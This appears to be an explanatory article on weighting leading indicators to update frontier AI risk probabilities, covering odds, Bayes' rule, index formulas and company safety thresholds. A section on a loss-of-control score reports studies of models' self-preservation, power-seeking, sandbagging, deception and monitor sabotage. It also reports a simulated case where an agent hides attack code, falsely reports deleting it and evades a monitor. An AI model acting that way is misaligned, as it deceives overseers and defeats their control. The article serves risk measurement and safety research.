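# Combining leading risk indicators with weights to update frontier AI risk estimates

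## What leading indicators and risk estimates are

In frontier AI risk assessment, analysts try to judge how likely the most capable general-purpose AI systems are to contribute to serious harm, such as a crippling cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon, and how bad that harm would be. Most of these harms have never happened, so analysts cannot count past cases as a car insurer counts crashes. They instead use leading indicators, which are measurements they expect to change before the harm occurs, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. One indicator is rarely conclusive, so analysts have to weigh several, work out how far they should change a probability, and decide when an expert may overrule the calculated estimate.

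### Event, period and severity

A risk estimate is a stated probability or probability distribution for a defined harm over a defined period. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) follows safety engineering, where a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Older industries state their limits in this form. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Both limits specify the event, its severity and the period of operation the probability covers.

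The statement "AI risk is rising" doesn't specify an event, a period or a severity. The speaker may mean more online fraud this year or the loss of human control this century, and strong evidence about one may be only weak evidence about the other. Analysts can also seem to disagree only because they are using different periods. If an event has a 2% chance of happening every year, its chance over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, so an analyst who says 2% and another who says 10% may hold the same view. Severity matters because a new hacking tool could make an attack that costs $10 million much more likely while barely changing the chance of one that costs $1 billion.

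Risk ratings given in words can show that a risk has risen without showing by how much. In a report from early 2026, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, put the overall risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". In a later report, it still called the risk very low, but higher than before. By August the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). From the words alone, a reader cannot tell whether the probability went from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 5%, and so cannot check whether the incidents justified the change or how much the next incident should change the estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues,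 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts either a verbal score such as "moderate" or a numerical range.

To isolate the effect of AI, an estimate also needs a baseline. Baseline risk is the estimated risk without the AI capability in question, and uplift is the increase over that baseline due to AI. OpenAI, for example, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline when judging how much a model helps novices with biological or chemical threats, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models. Other developers compare a new model with their own previous one or with a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that these shifting baselines can hide a steady rise in total risk, because each model adds only a little to the last.

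### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator changes only after harm has occurred. Recorded losses from cyberattacks, for example, are good evidence, but they come too late to prevent those losses. Leading indicators give earlier warning but are weaker evidence, and the main kinds in AI fail in different ways.

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which a model receives a score, such as the share of known software flaws for which it can write a working attack. Benchmarks are quick to run, but they become less useful as models improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives the history of MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, close to human experts. Many leading models then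 clustered within a few points of one another. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning that it no longer separated the models and that a flat score could hide continuing progress.

Safeguard tests measure whether protections hold when someone tries to defeat them. Anthropic runs a bug bounty in which hundreds of outsiders have looked for ways past its safeguards, and the number and seriousness of their successes would be an indicator. A good result on a safeguard test is a reason to lower a risk estimate, unlike a high score on a capability test.

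Sarma and colleagues think the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest tracking measures such as the share of code changes or experiments that AI agents complete. AI companies hold most of this data, and it measures effort more directly than results, since extra automation may only keep progress at its present pace. One of the two tests for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore concerns results, requiring that AI has plausibly caused the rate of progress to double. If "effective scale" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate, because two years of growth would happen in one.

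Deployment figures record where people use AI and what they let it do, such as the number of autonomous agents operating in power grids or hospitals. A capable model with broad access presents a different danger from one that isn't connected to any important system. The data are limited, and Ziosi and colleagues find that researchers often have to reconstruct usage from voluntary reports, surveys and public registries.

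Whether a measurement is a leading or lagging indicator depends on which harm the risk estimate covers. For example, a count of small AI-assisted break-ins lags behind those break-ins, but it may rise before the much larger attack that an analyst is trying to anticipate. Reporting to the AI Incident Database and similar collections is voluntary, so a rising count can reflect more harm or just more diligent reporting.

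Any of these measurements becomes a key risk indicator when an assessor formally chooses it to inform a risk estimate and states how it bears on the risk.

### Prior, revised probability and odds

The prior probability is the estimate before a new reading arrives, and the revised probability is the estimate afterwards. The arithmetic is easier in odds, which compare the chance that an event happens with the chance that it does not:

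odds = p ÷ (1 − p), and p = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

A probability of 2% corresponds to odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 1 to 49. To update on an indicator reading, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if the harm is coming than if it is not. A likelihood ratio of 2 turns odds of 1 to 49 into 2 to 49, a probability of 3.9%. Doubling the odds of a rare event almost doubles its probability, but this approximation fails for common events. Doubling a probability of 60% would give an impossible 120%, whereas doubling the odds from 1.5 to 3 gives 75%.

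An estimate can be revised by mechanical update or by expert adjustment. In a mechanical update, someone applies a rule fixed in advance and exercises no judgement at the time. For example, a team might decide in January to double the odds if any model passes 80% on a certain benchmark, then double them in June when a model does. An expert adjustment is a deliberate change to the inputs or the result of that calculation. If an engineer discovers that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, she may argue that the score deserves a smaller multiplier or none at all. The January rule could not allow for the leak, but it also prevented anyone from explaining away an unwelcome score in June. Sarma and colleagues expect forecasters to need both methods, and compare the likely arrangement to quantitative finance, in which a collection of statistical models takes in many signals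 and human analysts adjust the output using their knowledge of the context.

### Readings that trigger safeguards

Most AI companies use indicators differently, as thresholds that trigger safeguards. In December 2025, METR found that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. The company describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a person with basic training significant help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards, and many of the policies require it to hold back deployment until it has done so. Google DeepMind adds a lower "alert threshold" to flag that a model may reach the main threshold before the next round of tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of such policies, gives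 a framework of this design 50% for its tracking of risk and recommends monitoring indicators other than capabilities and integrating them into one view of the risk.

A trigger has a clear consequence, but it discards information. A score just under the threshold leads to the same action as a score far below it, and so do five near misses on five different tests. A larger problem is that a trigger leaves out likelihood. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting these thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how probable the harm is. That probability depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Two countries might face the same model with the same score and threshold, but the risk is higher in a country whose hospitals take a year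 to repair software flaws than in one whose hospitals repair them within days. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which traces how a hazard leads to harm, rather than as its output.

Thresholds have proved hard to apply. Anthropic built its 2023 policy on if-then commitments of this kind. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had described a similar problem with its threshold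 for automated AI research. It had to rely on judgements "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that the threshold had been crossed. A probability can express partial knowledge that a yes-or-no threshold cannot, but it does not improve the underlying tests.

Anthropic's current policy keeps capability thresholds and adds Risk Reports, in which the company commits to assessing the risk that remains after safeguards, for each kind of threat and overall, every three to six months. This moves the policy from triggers towards estimates, but a verbal rating doesn't show how much a risk has changed.

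There is a serious case for keeping the triggers. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide whether a company should release a model, and they feared that a limit stated as a probability would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They advised companies to define an acceptable level of risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. On this view, a company can consider a revised estimate when making a decision but should not rely on it alone. The advice seems sound while nobody has shown that the estimates are accurate. Companies would still have a reason to improve them, because a company that derives its thresholds from a poor estimate will put them in the wrong place.

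### What two reviews in 2026 ask for

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management for unsolved problems. One is how to combine evaluations, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies (which measure how much AI improves people's ability to cause harm) into coherent models that can guide decisions. They classify this problem as a mismatch between frontier AI and established risk management, and direct it to developers, risk modellers, outside evaluators and businesses that deploy AI. They also ask how to present an estimate usefully without hiding its uncertainty, since a tidy score can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. They deliberately offer no solutions. They think structured expert judgement may be necessary where historical data are missing, but say its proper use and limits for frontier AI are underexplored.

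Sarma and colleagues review forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They call for integrated dashboards of leading indicators. Existing trackers follow computing power, hardware efficiency and training costs. Sarma and colleagues would add standard measures of AI's contribution to AI research, summaries of companies' test results against their own danger thresholds and, where feasible, figures on the use of autonomous agents in critical work. They also call for more frequent updates, because annual assessments would come too late if capabilities jump within months.

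The same review cautions against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The review also recommends explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This is consistent with its caution if crossing a threshold requires people to reassess the risk but leaves their conclusion open. A dashboard would supply the readings for that reassessment, but it would not show how far each reading should move a probability of harm. The review leaves the design of systems that combine many signals to future research.

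### A worked example

An invented case makes the methods easier to compare. The risk estimate is the probability of a major AI-enabled cyber incident in the next 12 months, and it starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. "Major" means direct losses of at least $1 billion. "AI-enabled" means that investigators find the attackers relied on an AI model for at least one essential step. Some of these attackers would have succeeded without AI, so the 2% is the total risk of such an incident rather than the uplift, which is the risk added by AI.

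Three indicators bear on the estimate:

- **Indicator A** is a benchmark of exploit development, the writing of code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The reading is that a model passes a set level.
- **Indicator B** is a benchmark made from hacking competitions, in which the model must break into practice systems. The reading is again that a model passes a set level.
- **Indicator C** is a safeguard test, in which skilled testers try to make a model assist with an attack. The reading is that the safeguards hold.

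A and B raise the estimate, but they draw on many of the same skills, so a model that passes one is likely to pass the other. C lowers the estimate, but only to the extent that attackers would use the model under test. Safeguards on one company's service do not stop a group that runs a different model on its own computers.

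## Adding weighted indicators into an index

The simplest way to combine several indicators is to build an index, a single score calculated from all of them. An index can rank AI models or track a trend, and it can be built without records of past disasters. Its maker has to choose the indicators, convert them to a common scale, set their weights and pick a formula, and each of these choices can change which model looks most dangerous.

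### Choosing the indicators and the scale

The choice of indicators sets some of the weights. In the cyber example, A and B measure hacking ability and C measures safeguards. If an analyst averages the three, ability makes up two-thirds of the index, although nobody decided that it matters twice as much as safeguards. A and B also overlap, which causes more trouble when the aim is to estimate a probability. The analyst must also make higher scores mean higher risk on every indicator. C measures the share of attacks that the safeguards stopped, so she replaces it with the share that got through.

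The readings then need a common scale, even if they are all percentages. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports results for Google's Gemini 4 Neon of 5.7% on chemical misuse and 8.0% on reward hacking. The first figure is the chance that an attacker breaks the safeguards in one attempt. The second is the share of runs in which the model, working as an agent, cheated to finish an ordinary task. The percentages alone don't show which result is worse.

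Even a single test's results can be put on different scales. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the same chemical test, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, so Gemini is about four times as easy to break on one attempt. If attackers try 100 times and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.943¹⁰⁰, or 99.7%, for Gemini and 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or 76%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. On this scale, Gemini's figure is less than a third higher. Which scale belongs in the index depends on how many times attackers are likely to try.

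The most common conversion is min-max scaling:

scaled score = (reading − low end) ÷ (high end − low end)

The result runs from 0 to 1. If 0 and 1 are set to the lowest and highest readings among the models tested, a new release can change every other model's score. Fixed endpoints avoid this, but someone has to justify them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, triple the median of 18%. If the scale had ended at the best current practice, that company would have scored 100% and the median company about 33%, even though neither had changed its practices.

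The score that counts as zero also affects the reading. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses will score about 25%. An improvement from 40% to 60% raises the unscaled score by half. If an analyst counts 25% as zero and 100% as one, the scaled scores are 0.20 and 0.47, and the same improvement more than doubles the reading.

Converting verbal ratings to numbers also requires an assumption about how far apart the ratings are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies, converts the letters A, B, C, D and F to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. This treats the step from F to D as equal to the step from B to A. The two steps may not be equal if an F means that a company has no safeguards at all.

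### Sums, geometric means and products

Suppose that each indicator x now lies between 0 and 1, with higher scores more dangerous, and that the weights w add up to 1. Three formulas are in common use:

- **Weighted sum:** w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- **Weighted geometric mean:** x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ
- **Plain product:** x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

With equal weights, the weighted sum is an ordinary average. In the geometric mean, each indicator is raised to the power of its weight, so an indicator with a larger weight affects the result more. The plain product has no weights, and it ranks models the same way as an equally weighted geometric mean because that mean is a power of the product.

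Two hypothetical AI systems show how much the formula matters. Each has a score for motive (how far it pursues goals its developers did not intend), capability (whether it could do serious damage) and evasion (whether it could get past monitoring).

| | Motive | Capability | Evasion | Average | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.416 | 0.072 |
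| System 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

System 1 is more dangerous according to the average, but System 2 is more dangerous according to the product. A given drop in one indicator lowers an average by the same amount however low that indicator already is, so System 1's high capability and evasion scores make up for its low motive score. A product responds to proportional changes instead. If System 1's motive score halved to 0.05, its capability score would have to double to compensate, but it is already 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1.

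Changing the weights can undo the reversal. Suppose motive has a weight of w and the other two indicators share the rest equally. The weighted sum then puts System 2 ahead if w is above about 47%, and the geometric mean puts System 1 ahead if w is below about 25%. It therefore makes little sense to argue about weights before agreeing on a formula.

A published index shows the same effect with real scores. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) rates companies' safety policies, so a high score is good. Google DeepMind and xAI both received 31% for risk analysis and evaluation. On setting a risk tolerance, which carries 35% of the weight, Google DeepMind scored 3% and xAI 57%. The remaining components must therefore average about 46% for Google DeepMind and 17% for xAI. A reader who saw only the totals would miss that xAI's policy scored much higher on risk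 tolerance and Google DeepMind's scored much higher, on average, on everything else.

Within that component, the Future of Life Institute gives 80% of the weight to whether a company defines its tolerance and 20% to the process for defining it. xAI scored 71% and 0%, so its weighted score is 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 0, or 57%. A geometric mean multiplies the scores, so the single zero would have made the result zero. That seems too harsh for a policy that does define a tolerance. The effect is more dangerous in an index of risk, where a zero is reassuring. If a test is too crude to detect evasion, the model will score 0 on evasion and the whole index will be 0, whatever the model can do.

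It is better to choose the formula based on how the harm comes about. If the harm requires every condition at once, multiplying the indicators fits, because removing any one condition prevents the harm. If any one condition is enough, taking the maximum fits better. For example, a model that is expert at cyberattacks but poor at biology is still dangerous, and averaging the two skills would understate the danger. A weighted sum fits when the indicators are imperfect measurements of the same thing, as A and B are of hacking skill.

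Indicator C fits none of these formulas neatly. If attackers have to use the tested model, they must get past its safeguards, so an analyst can multiply hacking ability by the share of attacks that get through. Perfect safeguards would then bring the index to zero, which would be wrong for attackers who use a different model.

### A score for loss of control

Motive, capability and evasion come from a real index. In November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, proposed a score for how close a model is to the conditions under which people could no longer control it. They borrowed the structure from criminology, which explains harmful conduct by a combination of motivation, ability and weak control. They divide the three factors into 13 aspects, which they measure with 29 tasks:

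- **Misaligned motive (M)** covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In one task, the researchers find dilemmas on which a model gives the same answer every time, attach a threat to its survival to that answer, and count how often it switches.
- **Harm-enabling capability (C)** covers autonomy, cyberattack skills, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tasks range from multiple-choice questions to working exploits that a program runs against real software.
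- **Monitoring evasion (E)** covers awareness of the situation, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), deception, persuasion and sabotage of the monitor. To measure sandbagging, the researchers ask about hazardous subjects twice, once telling the model that it is under evaluation and once that it is in unmonitored use, and record how far its accuracy drops under evaluation.

Every task gives a score from 0 to 1. The researchers average the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiply:

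loss-of-control score = M × C × E

The 13 models tested were five Qwen models from Alibaba, five open models from other developers (MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-k2.5), and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer releases had overtaken the last three by the time the paper appeared. The scores for all 13 ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

Huang and colleagues regard these scores as below the level that might enable loss of control. But the scores look smaller than they should because they are products of fractions. System 2, for example, is halfway up every scale but scores only 0.125. Taking the cube root returns the scores to the scale of the factors, where they range from about 0.39 to 0.55.

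To test whether the score predicts failures, the researchers built 400 simulated cases from 20 scenarios. In one, an agent analyses malicious software, keeps a hidden copy of the attack code and reports that it has deleted everything. A case counted as a failure only if the agent both did the dangerous thing and got past a monitor. GPT-4.1, an older model, served as the monitor. Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The score predicted less well which scenarios a given model would fail, with a correlation of 0.57 over all pairs of model and scenario.

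This is better evidence than most indices have, since few index makers check theirs against any outcome, but it is still weak. With 13 models, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the five Qwen models probably share many weaknesses. The outcome also resembles the score. Each scenario combines one aspect from each factor, and a failure requires the model to act badly, competently and unseen, which favors a score that multiplies the three factors. Some scenarios also give the model a motive. In the malware case, the agent's standing instructions are to archive the attack code, so a failure shows obedience to a harmful instruction at least as much as a goal of the model's own. A harder test would use scenarios designed by other researchers and compare the product with a plain average of the same 13 aspects.

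The separate factors may be more useful than the total. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capability, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, and Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to evasion. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5, had similar totals made up of different factor scores. The researchers also used the factor scores to choose how to train Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it against only the motives on which it scored above 0.3, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Training against all five motives lowered the rate equally but did more damage to the model's general abilities. When they also warned the monitor about the model's strongest methods of evasion, the rate fell to 22%.

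### When equal weights are good enough

The loss-of-control score gives every aspect within a factor the same weight. One defence of this choice comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1979 that a weighted sum often predicts nearly as well with equal weights as with weights fitted to past data, and that both tend to beat an expert's unaided judgement. His examples included psychiatric diagnosis and the success of graduate students. Equal weights avoid a problem with fitted weights, which pick up chance patterns in the sample and so lose accuracy on new cases, especially when the sample is small and there are many indicators.

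When indicators tend to rise together, their exact weights have little effect on how an index ranks models. For example, two indicators might have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. An index that gives the first indicator double weight would then have a correlation of 0.98 with an index that weights them equally, so the two indices would rank most models in the same order.

Dawes's argument depends on someone who knows the subject choosing relevant indicators. Each indicator must reliably rise or fall with the outcome, and the direction must be known. The indicators also need a comparable spread and should not have strong negative correlations with one another. If the correlation between the two indicators above were −0.5, the agreement between the indices would drop to 0.87. If one of them had the wrong sign, an equally weighted index would have no correlation with the correct one.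 Equal weights also do badly when one indicator matters and the rest are noise. With five unrelated indicators, only one of which matters, the average has a correlation of just 0.45 with that indicator.

The loss-of-control score meets some of these conditions better than others. For some of its indicators, it is doubtful that a higher score means higher risk. Half of a model's curiosity score is how often it asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which most users would want it to do. Awareness of monitoring is also a doubtful sign of risk. Models averaged 0.71 on it, but only 0.18 on sandbagging and 0.21 on sabotage, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness but little willingness to act on it.

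Scores also vary more across models for some aspects than for others. Those for weapons-related knowledge ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74. Because this aspect makes up one-third of the capability factor, it can separate two models by at most 0.05 on that factor. Autonomy and cyber skills have the same nominal weight, but their scores vary much more, so they have far more influence on the ranking.

A bigger obstacle to applying Dawes to catastrophic risk is that nobody has a record of outcomes for AI catastrophes. Dawes could compare equal and fitted weights because he knew how the patients and students had turned out. Without such a record, equal weights are a sensible default until better evidence arrives from past records or forecasters. Dawes's argument is also about sums, so it gives some support to averaging the five motives but none to multiplying the three factors.

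### A capability trigger and a safety trigger

Regulators can keep indicators separate so that a high score on one doesn't hide a low score on another. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes this for the EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter testing and oversight on general-purpose models classified as posing "systemic risk". Vanschoren wrote it as an outside expert for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

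Under the proposal, a model sets off a capability trigger by performing well on general benchmarks and a safety trigger by showing harmful tendencies in targeted tests. Vanschoren argues that capability alone is a poor guide, because an advanced model may be safe and a less advanced one may still help with a cyberattack. The study recommends classifying models on a "combination" of the two triggers. Readers could take this to mean that a model must set off both.

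A rule that requires both triggers can give very different results from one that requires either. Suppose the capability trigger is a score of 0.7 and the safety trigger is a 30% failure rate on safety tests. One model scores 0.95 and fails 29% of the tests, while another scores 0.70 and fails 30%. Requiring both triggers flags only the second model, although the first is far more capable and fails almost as many tests. Requiring either trigger flags both models, but it also flags a weak model that fails every safety test and could hardly harm anyone.

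Vanschoren's testing plan falls between the two. Every model would first take cheap tests of general capability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that stay below the capability threshold and show no warning signs would usually be exempt from further testing. The rest would go on to expensive safety tests, as would any model intended for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited testing budget, and the exceptions catch some cases that a strict "both" rule would miss. A good safety result deserves less trust when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, so there is a strong case for letting the capability trigger suffice on its own for such models.

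### Concordia AI's Risk Index

In 2025, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers models from 15 leading developers and publishes a Risk Index in each of four domains to track risk over time. According to its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index that any model had reached was 31% higher than a year earlier in cyber offence, 38% higher in biological risk, 17% higher in chemical risk and 50% higher in loss of control.

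Because these figures track a record high, they can never fall, and one unusually risky model can raise them. Over the same year, risk from the GPT and Claude families stayed low in every domain. Cyber, biological and chemical risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell, while Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply. The record high is a useful warning if one bad model is enough to cause a disaster, but it is a poor measure of the risk from the models that most people use.

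Concordia also gives each model separate scores for capability and safety, which explain some of the movement. Reasoning models, which work step by step before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. Concordia uses the two scores to identify a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of these were reasoning models. This comparison avoids disputes over weights because it uses none, but it can't rank a very capable model with good safeguards against a weaker one with poor safeguards.

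The newest editions report larger changes. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. New tests or a new formula can raise an index even when the models stay the same, so a comparison with 2025 is sound only if the old models also have scores on the new version.

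### Why a 50% rise in an index is not a 50% rise in risk

The size of a percentage rise in an index depends on the formula, so the 50% rise in loss of control doesn't mean that the risk itself rose by half. If the product of three factors rises by 50%, their geometric mean rises by only 14%, because the cube root of 1.5 is about 1.14. Both formulas use the same test results and rank every model in the same order, and neither percentage is the true one. The choice of zero point also affects the percentage, as the multiple-choice test showed.

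Even if an index correlates strongly with bad outcomes, a 50% rise in the index may not mean a 50% rise in risk. Suppose the failure rate in a set of simulations always equals 0.10 plus 1.5 times the index, so the correlation is a perfect 1. If the index rises by 50%, from 0.08 to 0.12, the failure rate rises by only about 27%, from 22% to 28%. The failure rate in a simulation also differs from the probability of a real disaster. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the International AI Safety Report warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict risk in the real world.

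The same rise in the index can also have causes that differ greatly in importance. Suppose an analyst multiplies a model's hacking ability, scored at 0.6, by the share of attacks that get past its safeguards, 20%, to get an index of 0.12. The index rises to 0.18 if ability rises to 0.9 or if the safeguards let through 30% of attacks. The greater ability might make a billion-dollar attack possible for the first time, but the weaker safeguards might make almost no difference if attackers can already get the same help from an open model with no safeguards.

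An analyst who put the chance of a major cyber incident at 2% can't raise that estimate to 3% just because an index rose by half. She first needs a likelihood ratio for that rise.

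## Updating a probability from several indicators

In the cyber example, suppose an analyst thinks a model has a 60% chance of passing A, the exploit benchmark, if a major incident will occur in the next 12 months, and a 20% chance if not. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3. A pass is correlated with a future incident because the hacking skill that lets a model pass also makes an attack easier.

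Suppose also that the ratio is 2 for a pass on indicator B (the hacking competitions) and 0.8 for indicator C (the safeguards holding). These numbers are invented, and real ones have to come from past records or forecasters.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let H stand for the incident, E for the reading, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. There are two ways to write the probability that both occur:

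P(H) × P(E | H) = P(E) × P(H | E)

Dividing both sides by P(E) gives Bayes' rule, and the same steps give the probability that no incident is coming:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(not H) × P(E | not H) ÷ P(E)

If we divide the upper line by the lower one, P(E) cancels:

revised odds = prior odds × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)]

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A pass on A turns odds of 1 to 49 (a probability of 2%) into 3 to 49 (5.8%). If the three readings are independent, their ratios multiply to 3 × 2 × 0.8 = 4.8, and the estimate rises from 2% to 8.9%.

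Independence here means that someone who already knew whether the incident was coming would learn nothing about one reading from another. This is very unlikely to hold for A and B, which draw on many of the same skills, so 8.9% is probably too high.

### Weights of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log revised odds = log prior odds + log ratio for A + log ratio for B + log ratio for C

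In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the logarithm of the ratio the weight of evidence. He credits the idea partly to Alan Turing, who used it to break German naval codes in the Second World War. Turing measured the weight in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 gives 10 decibans, and a ratio of 2 gives about 3.

| | Odds or ratio | Decibans |
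|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 49 | −16.9 |
| A: model passes | 3 | +4.8 |
| B: model passes | 2 | +3.0 |
| C: safeguards hold | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Revised odds | 4.8 to 49 | −10.1 |

I. J. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive, so the weight of C's reading is close to the limit of what an expert could notice.

A weight of evidence depends on the indicator's reading, unlike a benchmark's weight in an index, which is the same whatever the score. A pass on A has a weight of +4.8 decibans. A fail has a weight of −3.0 decibans, because its probability is 0.4 if the incident is coming and 0.8 if it isn't. However important its subject, an indicator has a weight of zero if each of its readings is equally probable whether or not the incident is coming.

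Even correct weights can mislead in a particular case. *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) gives Turing's result that when the total weight of evidence follows a bell curve, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. Suppose a set of indicators supplies 9 decibans in favour of the truth on average, enough to multiply the odds by 8. The standard deviation is then also about 9, so the total will favour the wrong answer about 15% of the time.

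### Checking the ratios before a reading arrives

An analyst can check her ratios for consistency before anyone runs the test. Using A alone, she expects a pass with this probability:

0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.208, or 20.8%

A pass would take her estimate to 5.8%, and a fail would take it to 1.0%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average back to her starting point:

0.208 × 5.8% + 0.792 × 1.0% = 2%

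The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists this rule as "conservation of expected evidence". If the average were higher than 2%, the analyst would expect the test to raise her estimate, so she should raise it now. Good describes an equivalent check by Turing that doesn't need a prior. If no incident is coming, the ratios must average 1. For A, the average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

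An indicator that can only raise the estimate fails this check. Suppose the analyst moves to 5.8% when a model passes A but stays at 2% when it fails. Her average estimate after the test is 2.8%, so she can expect to become more worried before seeing the result. If no incident is coming, each such indicator multiplies the odds by 1.4 on average, because 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Ten independent indicators of this kind would multiply the odds by 29 on average. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake with C and let the indicator only lower the estimate. If the estimate falls when the safeguards hold, it has to rise when they fail.

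The absence of a warning is also evidence, and its strength depends on how probable the warning was. For example, a monthly count of AI-assisted break-ins might have a 5% chance of jumping if a major incident is coming and a 0.5% chance if not. A jump would then have a likelihood ratio of 10. A month without one would have a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.95, which barely changes the estimate. Twelve independent quiet months would have a combined ratio of about 0.57, which lowers the odds of an incident by about 43%.

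A month without warning signs is evidence of lower risk only if someone was checking for them. If nobody ran a test, there is no reading and the likelihood ratio is 1. If a company ran the test but withheld the score, that may be evidence of higher risk, because companies may be more willing to publish reassuring results.

The same arithmetic handles more than two outcomes, so an analyst doesn't have to throw away the difference between a near miss and a score far below the threshold. Suppose A's pass mark is 80%, and she splits the fails into two bands:

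| Score on A | Probability if incident coming | Probability if not | Ratio | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 5.8% |
| 50% to 80% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.5% |
| Below 50% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5% |

A near miss now lowers the estimate only slightly. The extra detail requires two more judgements, and the ratios must still average 1 if no incident is coming.

### Double counting

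When readings overlap, the weights still add, but each weight has to allow for the readings already used. Good writes the rule like this, where W is the weight of evidence:

W(A and B) = W(A) + W(B, given A)

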